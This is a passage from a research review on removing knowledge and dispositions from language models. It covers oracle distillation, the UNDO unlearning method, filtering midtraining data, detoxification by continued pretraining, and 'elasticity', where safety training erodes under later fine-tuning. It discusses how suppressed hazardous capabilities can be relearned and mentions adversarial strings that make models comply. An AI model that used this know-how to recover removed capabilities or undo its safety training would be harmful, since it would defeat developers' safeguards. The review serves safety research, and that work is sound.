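where the sum covers every possible next token $x$. The divergence is zero when both models give every token the same probability. For comparison, Lee and colleagues trained a model with random starting weights to copy the same oracle. They repeated the whole experiment with 300-million-parameter models that learned arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the removed topic.

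In both experiments, the divergence fell close to zero, so the formerly bilingual model predicted Korean about as badly as the oracle did. Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. They tried ten learning rates and recorded the fastest recovery. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle, while the student that had started from random weights took about as long as the oracle. The arithmetic models behaved the same way.

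Both students had copied the same teacher on the same kind of text but had different starting weights, so the faster relearning must have come from something the original training had left in the starting weights. Lee and colleagues conclude that training a model to match the outputs of a model never exposed to the topic, even almost perfectly, is probably not enough to remove a capability.

The settings make this result especially discouraging for filtered continued pretraining. The copying run rewarmed the language model to the peak learning rate of its pretraining, and the arithmetic model to a higher one. It made a full pass through the training text and directly trained the model to predict Korean badly, which filtered text cannot do. The comparison is imperfect because the model was still trained on Korean text during the run, which may have kept some of its Korean features in use.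 Training on English alone might have weakened those features further.

### Damaging the network and rebuilding it

Developers rarely have an oracle to copy, and if they did, they could release it. Lee and colleagues therefore tried using suppressed models as teachers. One of their methods, MaxEnt, trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on text about the removed topic. It raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38 and the loss on English only from 4.94 to 4.99. The suppressed model relearned Korean quickly, as suppressed models usually do. But a student trained from random weights to copy it relearned Korean much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle. The student learned only from the teacher's outputs, which no longer contained much useful Korean, and had none of the weights where the Korean remained.

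Training a student from random weights takes as long as training a new model. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, which keeps part of the old network. It has three steps:

1. Suppress the topic with an ordinary unlearning method. The resulting model is the teacher.
2. Copy the teacher and damage the copy by mixing its weights with random noise.
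3. Train the damaged copy to match the teacher's outputs until it has recovered its general performance.

The second step uses the formula

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new network. $\alpha$ sets how much of the old network to replace, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. With $\alpha=0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha=\beta=1$ the result is a new random network. Suppose that a weight is 0.5, the noise is 0.2, $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The damaged weight is then $0.4\times0.5+0.6\times0.1\times0.2=0.212$. Nearly all of the change comes from shrinking the old weight, and Lee and colleagues found that the strength of the noise usually mattered much less than $\alpha$. UNDO could even work with no noise at all.

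The more UNDO damaged the network, the more slowly the network relearned the topic and the longer it took to repair. On a scale where the suppressed model scores 0 and the model trained on filtered data scores 1, resistance to relearning Korean rose roughly in proportion to the training needed for repair. For multiplication and division, mild damage added little resistance, and useful gains began at a damage strength $\alpha$ of about 0.55. At full strength, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained from scratch on filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute.

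The actual saving may be even smaller, because Lee and colleagues measured compute in training steps, and each distillation step also has to run the teacher. If the batches are equally large, a teacher of the same size adds roughly a third to the compute for each step, which would bring the total to between 80% and 107% of the compute for retraining. UNDO's clearer advantage is that it needs labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

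A smaller repair budget was not enough for a real base model. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, which Google had trained on 2 trillion tokens, and repaired it with only 300 million, or 0.015% as many. They shrank the weights without adding noise. The model's scores on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, were as follows:

| $\alpha$ | MMLU after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
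| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

Lee and colleagues used the mildest setting for their tests on dangerous biology and cybersecurity. UNDO made the suppressed models harder to retrain, but it was not clearly better than other methods once they accounted for the lost general ability. In the small language and arithmetic models, repairing the damage at $\alpha=0.6$ had taken about 35% and 20% of the pretraining corpus, respectively. They attribute the poor result to too little training and the lack of Google's original data, and expect that a company with the data and the means to train for longer would do better.

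Training on filtered text could also repair the model without a teacher. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) describes a related method for image classifiers that resets a chosen share of the weights and needs no forget set. When a network had to forget a random tenth of its training images, how well it forgot depended on both the learning rate and the share of weights reset, and changing the share improved some measures of success while worsening others. A language model would need a similar search for good settings, with a substantial repair run for each setting tried.

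If UNDO's proportions held for the 6.9-billion-parameter models discussed earlier, full removal would take 12,000 to 16,000 H100 hours, not counting the compute for the teacher. Continued pretraining on a billion tokens of filtered text takes about 36 H100 hours. It needs so little compute because it leaves most of the network unchanged, including the parts that store the topic.

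## What does filtering only the last stage of training achieve?

A developer who is still training a model can filter only the midtraining data. The model has to go through that stage anyway, so filtering the data takes almost no extra work. This probably stops the model from learning more about the filtered topic but leaves most of what the model learned about it in pretraining. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, although the necessary models and data are public.

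### Why a short last stage matters

Ettinger and colleagues gave midtraining less than 2% of their tokens but relied on it for large gains in mathematics and code. According to *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, noisy web text brings diminishing returns late in training, and switching to better data helps the model keep improving. Tu and colleagues add that developers often save their best data for the period when the learning rate falls fastest. Updates in that period are small, but little training follows that could overwrite them.

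The last stage of training does not move the weights unusually far for its length. In *Deep Ignorance*, the learning rate was raised back to 0.0003 for midtraining and decayed to zero over 11,921 steps. The learning rates at those steps add up to about 1.8, roughly a tenth of the 18.6 for pretraining, which is in line with midtraining's share of the tokens. Any outsized effect therefore probably comes from the choice of data and the final decay.

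Choosing data for midtraining already partly filters it. Mathematics and code made up almost 40% of Ettinger and colleagues' mix, while web pages and scientific papers made up about a third. A subject the developer doesn't select gets little reinforcement at the end of training, but the model was already trained on it during pretraining.

A mix rich in science can have the opposite effect. O'Brien and colleagues took 23% of their midtraining tokens from academic papers, partly to raise the unfiltered model's WMDP-Bio score and so give filtering a harder test. Their blocklist flagged about 34.5 million documents in pretraining and 8.3 million in midtraining. A filter on midtraining alone would catch only about a fifth of the flagged documents, after the model had trained on the rest.

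### A grid of filters by stage

In each stage, O'Brien and colleagues tried the strong filter, which uses only the blocklist, and a weak one that adds the classifier's check. The table's last column averages the same four general tests as before.

| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | WMDP-Bio, robust multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | LAMBADA | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
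| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 47.08% | 56.05% |
| Strong | Strong | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 47.29% | 55.53% |
| Strong | Weak | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 54.05% | 57.88% |
| Weak | Weak | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 51.81% | 57.37% |
| Weak | Strong | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% | 48.86% | 56.22% |

All four filtered models score much lower on the topic than the unfiltered one, but the differences among them are small and inconsistent. Strengthening the midtraining filter lowered the cloze score by 2.3 points after strong pretraining filtering and by 0.6 points after weak filtering, but raised the multiple-choice score by about 1.4 points in both cases. With 868 questions, the sampling error on each multiple-choice score is about 1.6 points, so the table is not enough to rank the four combinations on the topic.

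The strength of the midtraining filter affected general performance more clearly. Models with the weak filter scored 0.8 to 1.6 points higher on MMLU and 3 to 7 points higher on LAMBADA. The deletions may not fully explain this difference, because O'Brien and colleagues replaced some of the deleted midtraining documents with scientific ones that had passed the classifier.

The grid doesn't measure late filtering, because it has no model with unfiltered pretraining and filtered midtraining, the combination closest to filtered continued pretraining. It also has no model with filtered pretraining and unfiltered midtraining, which would measure how much a model can learn about the topic from midtraining alone. With three filter settings for each stage (none, weak and strong), the grid covers five of the nine possible combinations.

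### The missing run

O'Brien and colleagues released the unfiltered model as it stood after 500 billion tokens, along with the midtraining data and their filtering code. Anyone with enough computing power could therefore fill the gap:

1. Run the strong filter over the midtraining data, and repeat some of the remaining documents to bring the total back to 50 billion tokens.
2. Train the unfiltered checkpoint on this text for 11,921 steps, with the original batch size and learning-rate schedule.
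3. Test the result on the removed topic, on general biology and on unrelated subjects, then run the relearning test.

By O'Brien and colleagues' figures, the training would take about 1,400 H100 hours. At the price Tice and colleagues paid, that is roughly 2,500 dollars. A good experiment would compare five models, two of which already exist:

| Pretraining | Midtraining | Purpose | Released? |
|---|---|---|---|
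| Unfiltered | Unfiltered | Ordinary model | Yes |
| Unfiltered | Filtered | Effect of the late filter | No |
| Unfiltered | Same number of documents removed at random | Effect of losing and repeating data | No |
| Filtered | Unfiltered | What midtraining teaches about the topic | No |
| Filtered | Filtered | Nearly never-exposed model | Yes |

The experimenter should also test the unfiltered checkpoint that midtraining starts from. If the late-filtered model does worse on the topic than that checkpoint, it has forgotten or suppressed something. If it scores between the checkpoint and the ordinary model, the filter may only have prevented further learning. Exam scores could make these cases hard to tell apart, because about a sixth of the midtraining data consists of instructions and questions that teach a model to take tests. The loss on held-out documents about the topic would be a useful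 second measure.

The effect could easily be too small to detect in the exam scores. If each flagged document contributes equally to the model's knowledge, removing the last fifth of them would produce a fifth of the full filter's effect, or about 1.5 points on the multiple-choice questions, which is no larger than the sampling error. The true effect could be larger because the model was trained on those documents last, or smaller because Bordt and colleagues found that models best retained material that recurred throughout training. Repeating the training several times with the documents in different orders would help measure the effect.

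*KletterMix* (2026), a study of German training data, is a good template for the controls. It ran midtraining five times from the same released 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 checkpoint, changing only the proportion of text from the new dataset. Each run trained on 12 billion tokens using one machine with eight processors. All runs started with fresh optimizer averages and followed the same learning-rate schedule, so differences between the final models should mostly reflect the data.

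*Bergson* (2026) trained O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from papers on the removed topic, and calculated which tokens had helped the model most on WMDP-Bio. Retraining without the most influential 10% of tokens raised the loss on the test by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. This method could help a developer choose what to delete from midtraining data. But the model had barely encountered the topic before, so the experiment measured how well deleting tokens prevents new learning rather than whether it makes a model forget what it already knows.

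### Filters that start partway through training

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* is the closest published test of late filtering. It trained models of up to 521 million parameters and varied the point at which training stopped rewarding them for predicting medical words. It again measured the compute ratio between each filtered model and an unfiltered model equally weak at medicine.

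Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective by this measure. Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering only near the end is "exponentially worse" than filtering throughout. As a rough illustration, suppose each further delay of 40% of training made the filter another ten times less effective. A filter that covered only the last eleventh of training, the share taken up by midtraining in *Deep Ignorance*, would then be nearly 200 times less effective, and a compute ratio of 1,000 would shrink to about five.

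That extrapolation is crude because the experiment used a single decaying learning rate instead of a separate midtraining stage with selected data. Medical words also remained in the models' context, which may have preserved some of their medical knowledge. The delayed models had no relearning test, so it is unclear how much of the remaining effect was removal and how much was suppression.

Active suppression seems to depend less on an early start. Glarou and Jaggi began gradient ascent on medical documents at the start of training, after 20% (except in the 521-million-parameter model) or after 60%, keeping the number of suppression steps the same. Later starts generally made medicine harder to relearn. At 521 million parameters, a model suppressed from the beginning needed 13.5 times as many medical tokens to relearn medicine as one with filtering alone, and one suppressed from the 60% point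 needed 16 times as many. The late start was also worse for biology, raising the loss on biology questions by 1.02 over the unfiltered model, compared with 0.70 for the early start.

They suggest that a model separates medicine from neighbouring subjects as it trains, so early suppression disrupts features that the subjects share. All the models in this comparison trained on filtered text from the beginning, so suppression that started late had little medical learning to undo. In a smaller test with 113 million parameters, late suppression also slowed relearning when the training text was unfiltered, but it reduced general performance more for the same resistance. A developer who can intervene only late may therefore get more from using the unwanted documents as negative examples than from leaving them out.

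### Safety data introduced at different times

The most direct study of timing concerns behaviour. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. Every model began on text without harmful documents, except one that received the safety interventions from the start. The interventions came in three forms:

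- a language model rewrote harmful documents, keeping useful facts and explaining the dangers;
- the most harmful documents became conversations in which an assistant refuses a request;
- a special warning tag appeared at random points in harmful text, so the model learned to associate the two.

The early phase removes text, and the later phase mainly adds it. The table shows how much text each removes or adds, along with the models' accuracy on general tests.

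| Interventions begin after | Safe-only text | Text with interventions | Average of seven tests | TriviaQA (factual questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 600 billion | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| 20% | 120 billion | 480 billion | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 360 billion | 240 billion | 35.6% | 5.8% |
| 100% | 600 billion | None | 36.1% | 6.0% |

With ordinary text generation, the models that began the interventions at 20% or 60% complied with the fewest harmful requests. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe before post-training. After further training on harmless mathematics problems, starting the interventions at 20% worked best.

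Starting immediately worked best with SafeBeam, a method that generates several continuations at once and drops those most likely to lead to the warning tag. SafeBeam depends on the model having learned what the tag means, and the models that started earliest had the most training on it. A linear probe also distinguished safe from harmful text more accurately inside models that had started earlier. But when Sam and colleagues searched for strings of text that would make the models comply, the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted best under SafeBeam. With ordinary generation, timing made no noticeable difference to how well the models resisted this attack.

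Models that started the intervention later also received less intervention data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Sam and colleagues point out that more of this data did not consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing matters too. The TriviaQA scores fit a simpler explanation, that models learned fewer facts the longer they trained on safe-only text. The rewritten documents may have restored facts that filtering had removed, although Sam and colleagues attribute the better general scores to the quality of the synthetic data.

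These four models were trained first on filtered text and then on modified harmful material. Late filtering reverses that order, with unmodified harmful text first and safe text afterwards. None of the four was trained that way, so the benefits of delaying the modified material are not evidence that a developer can wait until midtraining to filter.

### What developers do

Model reports from 2025 and 2026 do not seem to describe any developer removing hazardous text only from the last stage of training, though developers seldom describe such filters in detail. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful content without saying what they removed, how much, or how they tested the result.

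*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering the pretraining data to remove sexual content and sensitive personal information, and lists detection of individual harms as future work. Ettinger and colleagues filtered their midtraining data only for questions from the tests they planned to use. This kept the model from scoring well by memorising answers, and was meant to make the evaluation fair rather than to make the model safe.

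There is little reason to filter only the midtraining data when training a new model. In O'Brien and colleagues' most compute-intensive set-up, filtering the pretraining data took about 0.2% of the compute used to train the model, and only about a quarter of the filter's total compute. Late filtering makes more sense when pretraining has already finished, or when a developer discovers a new hazard too late to start again.

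Developers more often use short midtraining runs to judge data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an earlier model from the Allen Institute, describes 19 of these runs, called microanneals. Together they used 130 billion tokens, less than three full midtraining runs of 50 billion tokens each. The microanneals tested small collections of mathematical text, some of which helped even as a small part of the mix. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues standardised the method. They mixed 5 billion tokens from a candidate dataset with 5 billion from the web, then compared the result with a run on 10 billion web tokens. They also tested promising datasets together in full candidate mixes, since a dataset that helps alone may not help in combination.

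This design measures what a dataset adds, so comparing filters would require a change. If the starting model can already answer questions about the topic, a short run with a good filter and one with a bad filter may end with almost the same score. Differences between filters would be easier to detect starting from O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered checkpoint. The experimenter could train one copy per candidate filter, each on 10 billion tokens that had passed that filter, using roughly 280 H100 hours per copy. A copy trained on text from a filter that misses more of the topic should score higher on it than the others. Such runs could help a developer choose a filter for a new model, but they would not show whether training on text from the same filter could remove knowledge from an existing model.

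## Does training on filtered text change behaviour more readily than knowledge?

Short training runs on selected text have made language models much less likely to write toxic language, although runs of that length should leave most factual knowledge in place. A likely reason is that a disposition is how often a model does each of the things it can already do. A base model trained on a large part of the web can write either an insult or a polite reply, and a small change in how strongly it favours one over the other affects every context in which the choice comes up. Facts have no such common setting, so training would have to weaken them one at a time.

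*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) similarly separates making accessible behaviours more likely from expanding the set of behaviours a model can reach. Filtered continued pretraining has to shrink that set to remove knowledge, but it may only have to make one behaviour rare to change a disposition.

### A worked example

Suppose that a model has learned to write both toxic and polite text. In context $c$ it chooses the toxic kind with probability $\pi$, so the probability that it continues with text $x$ is

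$$p(x\mid c)=\pi\,p_{\text{toxic}}(x\mid c)+(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{polite}}(x\mid c)$$

The disposition is $\pi$, or equivalently the log-odds $z=\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$. The ability to write toxic text is $p_{\text{toxic}}$.

If $\pi$ starts at 20%, $z$ is −1.39. Training that lowers $z$ by 3 divides the odds by about 20 and reduces $\pi$ to 1.2%. The model then writes toxic text about a sixteenth as often, but $p_{\text{toxic}}$ has not changed. A prompt that raises $z$ by 3, perhaps by opening with an insult, brings the rate back to 20%.

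The change barely affects the per-token loss on toxic documents. The choice of style contributes $-\ln\pi$ to a toxic document's total loss, and this term rises from 1.61 to 4.40. Over a document of 500 tokens, the increase is less than 0.006 per token.

If a model knows 1,000 unrelated facts, each the answer to a four-option question, making it forget one leaves the other 999 unchanged. A shift that all the facts share can hide them together, but it preserves the differences between them. Restoring the disposition means moving one number back, while a model that had truly lost the facts would need at least 2,000 bits of information to get them all right again.

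Polite text also trains the weighting directly. Under the formula above, each polite document pushes $z$ down in proportion to $\pi$, whatever its subject. A polite football report makes toxic writing slightly less likely, but it has no comparable effect on the model's knowledge of a fact about viruses. The push weakens as $\pi$ falls, so toxic writing becomes rare but its probability doesn't reach zero. The push is also weak in contexts that polite text seldom contains, such as the middle of an argument full of insults.

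A real model has no single number for toxicity, and the weighting varies with context. Still, the example gives two predictions to test. A short training run on filtered text should make toxic output much rarer, and a suitable prompt should still elicit it.

### GPT-2 after training on mild text

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran an early version of this test in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They scored web documents with Perspective API, an automated detector that gives each text a probability of being toxic. In a step called domain-adaptive pretraining, they then trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 for three passes on the least toxic 2% of an open replica of its training corpus, about 150,000 documents. For comparison, they trained another copy on the most toxic documents.

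Each model wrote 25 continuations for each of 100,000 sentence openings from the web, and also wrote text with no prompt. The table gives the chance that at least one of 25 short outputs had a toxicity score of 0.5 or more.

| Prompt | Original GPT-2 | After the least toxic text | After the most toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 9% | 93% |
| Non-toxic | 48% | 23% | 77% |
| Toxic | 88% | 59% | 96% |

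If each unprompted output is toxic with probability $q$, the chance of at least one toxic output in 25 is $1-(1-q)^{25}$. A fall in that chance from 33% to 9% means that $q$ fell from about 1.6% to 0.4%, a shift of roughly 1.5 in the log-odds. Language quality fell only slightly, with perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rising from 18.04 to 18.57 on general web text, an increase of 0.03 in the loss.

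After continued pretraining on filtered text, GPT-2 still responded to toxic prompts with toxic text more often than not, as the weighting account predicts. Gehman and colleagues asked whether a model could ever fully forget toxic training data this way, and suggested that GPT-2 might have memorised some of it.

This selection was much stricter than ordinary filtering, which would remove only the documents that counted as toxic, about 4% of GPT-2's training corpus. The model already imitates the remaining text most of the time, so continued training on it should shift the weighting less than training on the mildest 2%.

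The experiment also lacked a control run of the same length on ordinary text. The closest run used randomly chosen documents, some tagged as toxic or non-toxic. When the model was given the non-toxic tag, the unprompted figure fell only from 33% to 26%, so further training alone probably explains little of the larger drop. But the effect of ordinary text may depend on its source. *UniDetox* (2025) reports that training other models on text sampled from GPT-2 XL, with no attempt to make the text less toxic, also reduced their toxicity.

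Other papers support the main result. In *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022), further training on non-toxic text reduced toxic output on a harder set of prompts more than the existing methods tested. In *UniDetox*, training text designed to detoxify GPT-2 XL also worked on three newer models with about 7 billion parameters, without new settings for each.

### Larger models changed less

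In 2022, Wang, Ping and colleagues repeated the experiment on five models trained on the same corpus (*Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*). They compared training on mild web text with training on text that each model had written itself. To get the self-written text, they prompted each model to produce 100,000 documents and kept the less toxic half. The table again gives the chance that at least one of 25 outputs is toxic, averaged over all the prompts, with the rise in perplexity in brackets.

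| Parameters | Before | After mild web text | After the model's own mild text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 57% | 37% (+0.21) | 30% (+1.79) |
| 357 million | 58% | 43% (+0.15) | 36% (+1.21) |
| 1.3 billion | 59% | 43% (+0.22) | 37% (+1.01) |
| 8.3 billion | 59% | 45% (+0.26) | 38% (+1.05) |
| 530 billion | 59% | 49% (+1.05) | 43% (+1.59) |

All five models were about equally toxic at the start, so Wang and colleagues attribute the toxicity to the data rather than to model size. But the largest model's toxicity fell only about half as much as the smallest's. Doubling the amount of self-written text it trained on lowered its toxicity to 41%. Training for five passes instead of three lowered it to 39%, but average accuracy on nine other tasks fell 5.8 points below the original model's. Changing even a disposition in a very large model may therefore require more training and reduce accuracy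 on other tasks.

The training text has to be milder than what the model already writes. When Wang and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model on online comments that human annotators had marked as non-toxic, it became slightly more toxic. They suspect these comments were still harsher on average than the other training text. A filter that removes only the worst documents could fail in the same way.

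Wang and colleagues' most useful result for the weighting hypothesis comes from adapters, small layers added to a network whose original weights stay frozen. They trained adapters until toxicity matched that of the fully retrained models. In the 530-billion-parameter model, perplexity rose by 0.42 with adapters and by 1.05 with full retraining. The original weights kept everything they had stored about toxic language, and deleting the adapters would restore the old model exactly. So training can reduce toxic output as much as full retraining does without removing any knowledge.

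Automated toxicity scores correlated at 0.97 with human ratings averaged for each of 19 models, but they are imperfect. Gehman and colleagues found that the detector tended to give higher scores to text that resembled African American English, so a filter that relies on it may remove harmless writing by some groups. Wang and colleagues found that, after detoxification, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's perplexity rose on text about every ethnic group they tested, and rose most on text about Hispanic people.

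### Feedback throughout training or only at the end

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared starting early with starting late when training models to avoid three behaviours: toxic writing, revealing personal information, and breaking the style rules for Python code. They trained models of GPT-2's size on 3.32 billion tokens. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code, and five training objectives used the ratings in different ways.

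To filter the data, Korbak and colleagues dropped documents with poor average scores and repeated the rest to keep the amount of training the same. For conditional training, they kept all the text but put a "good" or "bad" tag before each sentence or line, then gave the finished model the "good" tag when it generated text. The other objectives lowered the probability of bad text or gave good text more weight.

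Conditional training worked best overall. It reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and kept general performance close to that of ordinary training. Filtering was the best or second-best method for preventing each behaviour, but for personal information and code style it reduced general ability more than any other objective. On toxicity, the model trained on all the toxic text with tags did better than the one trained without the most toxic documents, so knowing toxic language evidently does not have to make a model use it.

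The late-start runs took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of training and used each objective for the remainder, with a fresh learning-rate schedule. One of these runs was continued pretraining on filtered text, with a very large training budget. No late run matched conditional training from the start. On personal information, where lower scores are better, the early start scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when feedback covered the second half of training and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. An automated attacker also needed ten rounds of hostile prompts to make the early model reveal as much as the late model revealed after one.

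If a disposition were a single number, half of training should have been enough to set it. The late models may have needed separate corrections in many contexts, or the training pressure against the behaviour may have weakened as the behaviour became rare. The comparison also disadvantaged late conditional training, because the tags were new to a model that had already trained without them. Performance dropped for roughly the first 100 million tokens after the tags appeared, almost a third of the shorter late run.

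The advice to start as early as possible does not always hold. In the later timing experiment by Sam and colleagues, a delayed start sometimes worked better than an immediate one, and training only on safe text produced the least safe model before post-training. Both studies suggest that filtering alone is a poor way to produce good behaviour when a developer could label or rewrite the harmful text instead.

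### Why toxic training data can help

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that a model that knows more about toxicity can be easier to detoxify. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text, plus enough posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to make up 0% to 25% of the data. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at recognising toxic language. Linear probes on their internal activity also detected it more accurately, by about one percentage point on average.

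Li and colleagues then tried several ways to make the models less toxic, including steering and direct preference optimisation. As the model generates text, steering shifts the activity of selected parts of the network away from a direction that represents toxicity. Direct preference optimisation trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. The table gives the average toxicity of the models' outputs, from 0 to 100, on prompts from ToxiGen, which concerns demographic groups, and RealToxicityPrompts.

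| Treatment | Clean text, ToxiGen | 10% 4chan, ToxiGen | Clean text, RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan, RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 |
| Preference optimisation | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 |

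The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model without treatment, but less toxic under every treatment in the table. The strong-steering row exaggerates the 4chan model's advantage because the steering damaged that model more, raising its loss on general text to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model. Weak steering is a fairer comparison, with losses of 2.65 for the 4chan model and 2.63 for the clean model. The benefit peaked at around 10% 4chan text.

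Li and colleagues think that a rarely seen concept shares its internal direction with unrelated concepts, so steering against it also disturbs the others. In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve features, more data on a rare feature made its direction more distinct. That may explain the steering results, but it is less clear why preference optimisation also improved, since it involves no such direction.

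These findings separate toxic output from knowledge of toxicity more clearly than the earlier findings do. They also reverse the usual ranking, in which filtering from scratch works better than filtering late. A base model that has already read toxic text may be better placed to learn to avoid it than one that never has. Li and colleagues did not test continued training on filtered text as a treatment, so nobody knows whether it would also benefit from that earlier exposure.

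The lesson may not carry over to hazardous facts, since a model can refuse to help make a weapon without knowing how to make one. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that filtering out medical text did not harm alignment, and that its effect could combine with that of later refusal training.

### Drift back towards pretraining

An easy change of disposition may be easy to reverse. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, use the term elasticity for a model's tendency to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining. Their theory treats a model as a compressor of all its training data. When further training disturbs it, the change in how well it fits each dataset $D_i$ is inversely proportional to the dataset's size:

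$$\Delta D_{\text{KL}}(D_i)\propto\frac{1}{|D_i|}$$

If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as a later safety stage, the fit to the safety data should worsen about 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. The derivation assumes a particular heavy-tailed distribution of text and doesn't account for the order of training on the datasets, so the exact ratio is not very reliable.

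Ji and colleagues found that fine-tuned models moved back towards the base model more easily than they moved further from it. They trained Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and saved three successive versions of each. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers consistently gave a lower loss than training the earlier version on the later one's answers, though the difference was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case).

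They also trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Behaviour deteriorated quickly at first, then levelled off. The initial drop was faster in larger models and in later pretraining checkpoints of one small model.

The models with the most positive training behaved worst after training on the negative examples. A single weighting cannot explain this. If two models differ only in one log-odds value and receive the same training, the one that starts higher may fall faster, but it should never fall below the other. The first stage must have changed something else, perhaps how sensitive the weights were to further training.

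The second stage used examples chosen to reverse the first, so the test measures how easily someone could undo a disposition on purpose. It does not show that ordinary text would have the same effect. For an open-weight model, though, deliberate reversal is the main worry. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites other safety studies for a similar asymmetry, that behaviour learned in pretraining is harder to remove than behaviour learned later. Continued pretraining on filtered text could therefore reduce toxic output quickly and still leave a model that produces it again after a little fine-tuning.

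### The comparison nobody has made

No published experiment seems to have measured both a fact and a disposition in the same base model after a single run of continued pretraining on filtered text. Separate studies measured toxic output and the forgetting of specific facts, and they used different models, amounts of text and degrees of filtering. The closest evidence comes from Luo and colleagues' small grammar models, which stopped producing the deleted forms long before they lost the ability to interpret them.

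The line between behaviour and knowledge is also less clear than the worked example suggests. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) studied a rule that tells a model when a person's name should override the more common pronoun. In a model with 11.5 million parameters, changing the pronoun statistics of the training text could remove the rule without deleting any examples of it. Continued pretraining on a different mix could also undo the rule, and the overall loss did not reveal the change. The rule is a piece of knowledge, but it competes with a default, and training can change which one the model follows. The same may be true of factual questions that have a common wrong answer.

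Recognising toxic language and writing it are well-matched measures of knowledge and behaviour, because a model learns both from the same documents. An experimenter could remove those documents and a factual topic that takes up a similar share of the corpus, then continue training the base model on the rest. A second copy would train on the same number of unfiltered tokens. *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) used a similar control when it added documents about welfare to several models' training data.

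The share of the distance to a never-exposed model, defined earlier for the loss, works for a disposition too if log-odds take the place of the loss:

$$\phi_{\text{disposition}}=\frac{z_{\text{unfiltered}}-z_{\text{filtered}}}{z_{\text{unfiltered}}-z_{\text{never-exposed}}}$$

If the hypothesis is right, this share should be much larger for toxic writing than for recognising toxicity or for the factual topic. A relearning test on a few toxic documents would then measure how long the change lasts. The experiment would be feasible at the model size Li and colleagues used. Each of their models took at most 12 hours to train on 16 H100s, so the never-exposed model would need fewer than 200 GPU-hours.

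## Why are added documents easier to imitate than removed ones?

Adding documents late changes only the order of the training text. A model that trains on $D$ and then on the added text $A$ has trained on the same text as one that had $A$ mixed in from the start. But a model that trains on $D$ and then on the retained text $R$ has still trained on the forget set $F$.

### What a document adds to each step

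Suppose that added documents make up a share $s$ of every batch, with retained text making up the rest. If $g_A$ is the gradient of the loss on the added documents, a small step changes that loss by

$$\Delta L_A\approx-\alpha\left[s\lVert g_A\rVert^2+(1-s)\,g_A\cdot g_R\right]$$

The first term always lowers the loss, regardless of how the two gradients relate. It is usually largest for documents that are new to the model, because text the model predicts badly tends to produce large gradients.

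The same formula gives the effect of leaving a topic out. If the continued run still included the topic at its old share $f$, the topic's loss would change by

$$\Delta L_F\approx-\alpha\left[f\lVert g_F\rVert^2+(1-f)\,g_F\cdot g_R\right]$$

Filtering deletes the first term, so the model doesn't learn from more documents on the topic, but the step doesn't reverse what it learned from earlier ones. Reversing that would take a term of the opposite sign, $+\lVert g_F\rVert^2$, which comes from gradient ascent on the topic's documents. Gradient ascent is an unlearning method, and it needs the documents that the filter removed.

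A model also has little time to forget documents added late in training. The forgetting curve that Chang and colleagues measured implies that a model has forgotten much less of the documents from its last 240 training steps than of those from 100,000 steps earlier. A developer removing a topic has to wait for the model to forget it in the same way.

Adding documents also specifies what the model should do, whereas removing them leaves its behaviour to depend on the rest of the corpus.

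### Four models with different text about AI

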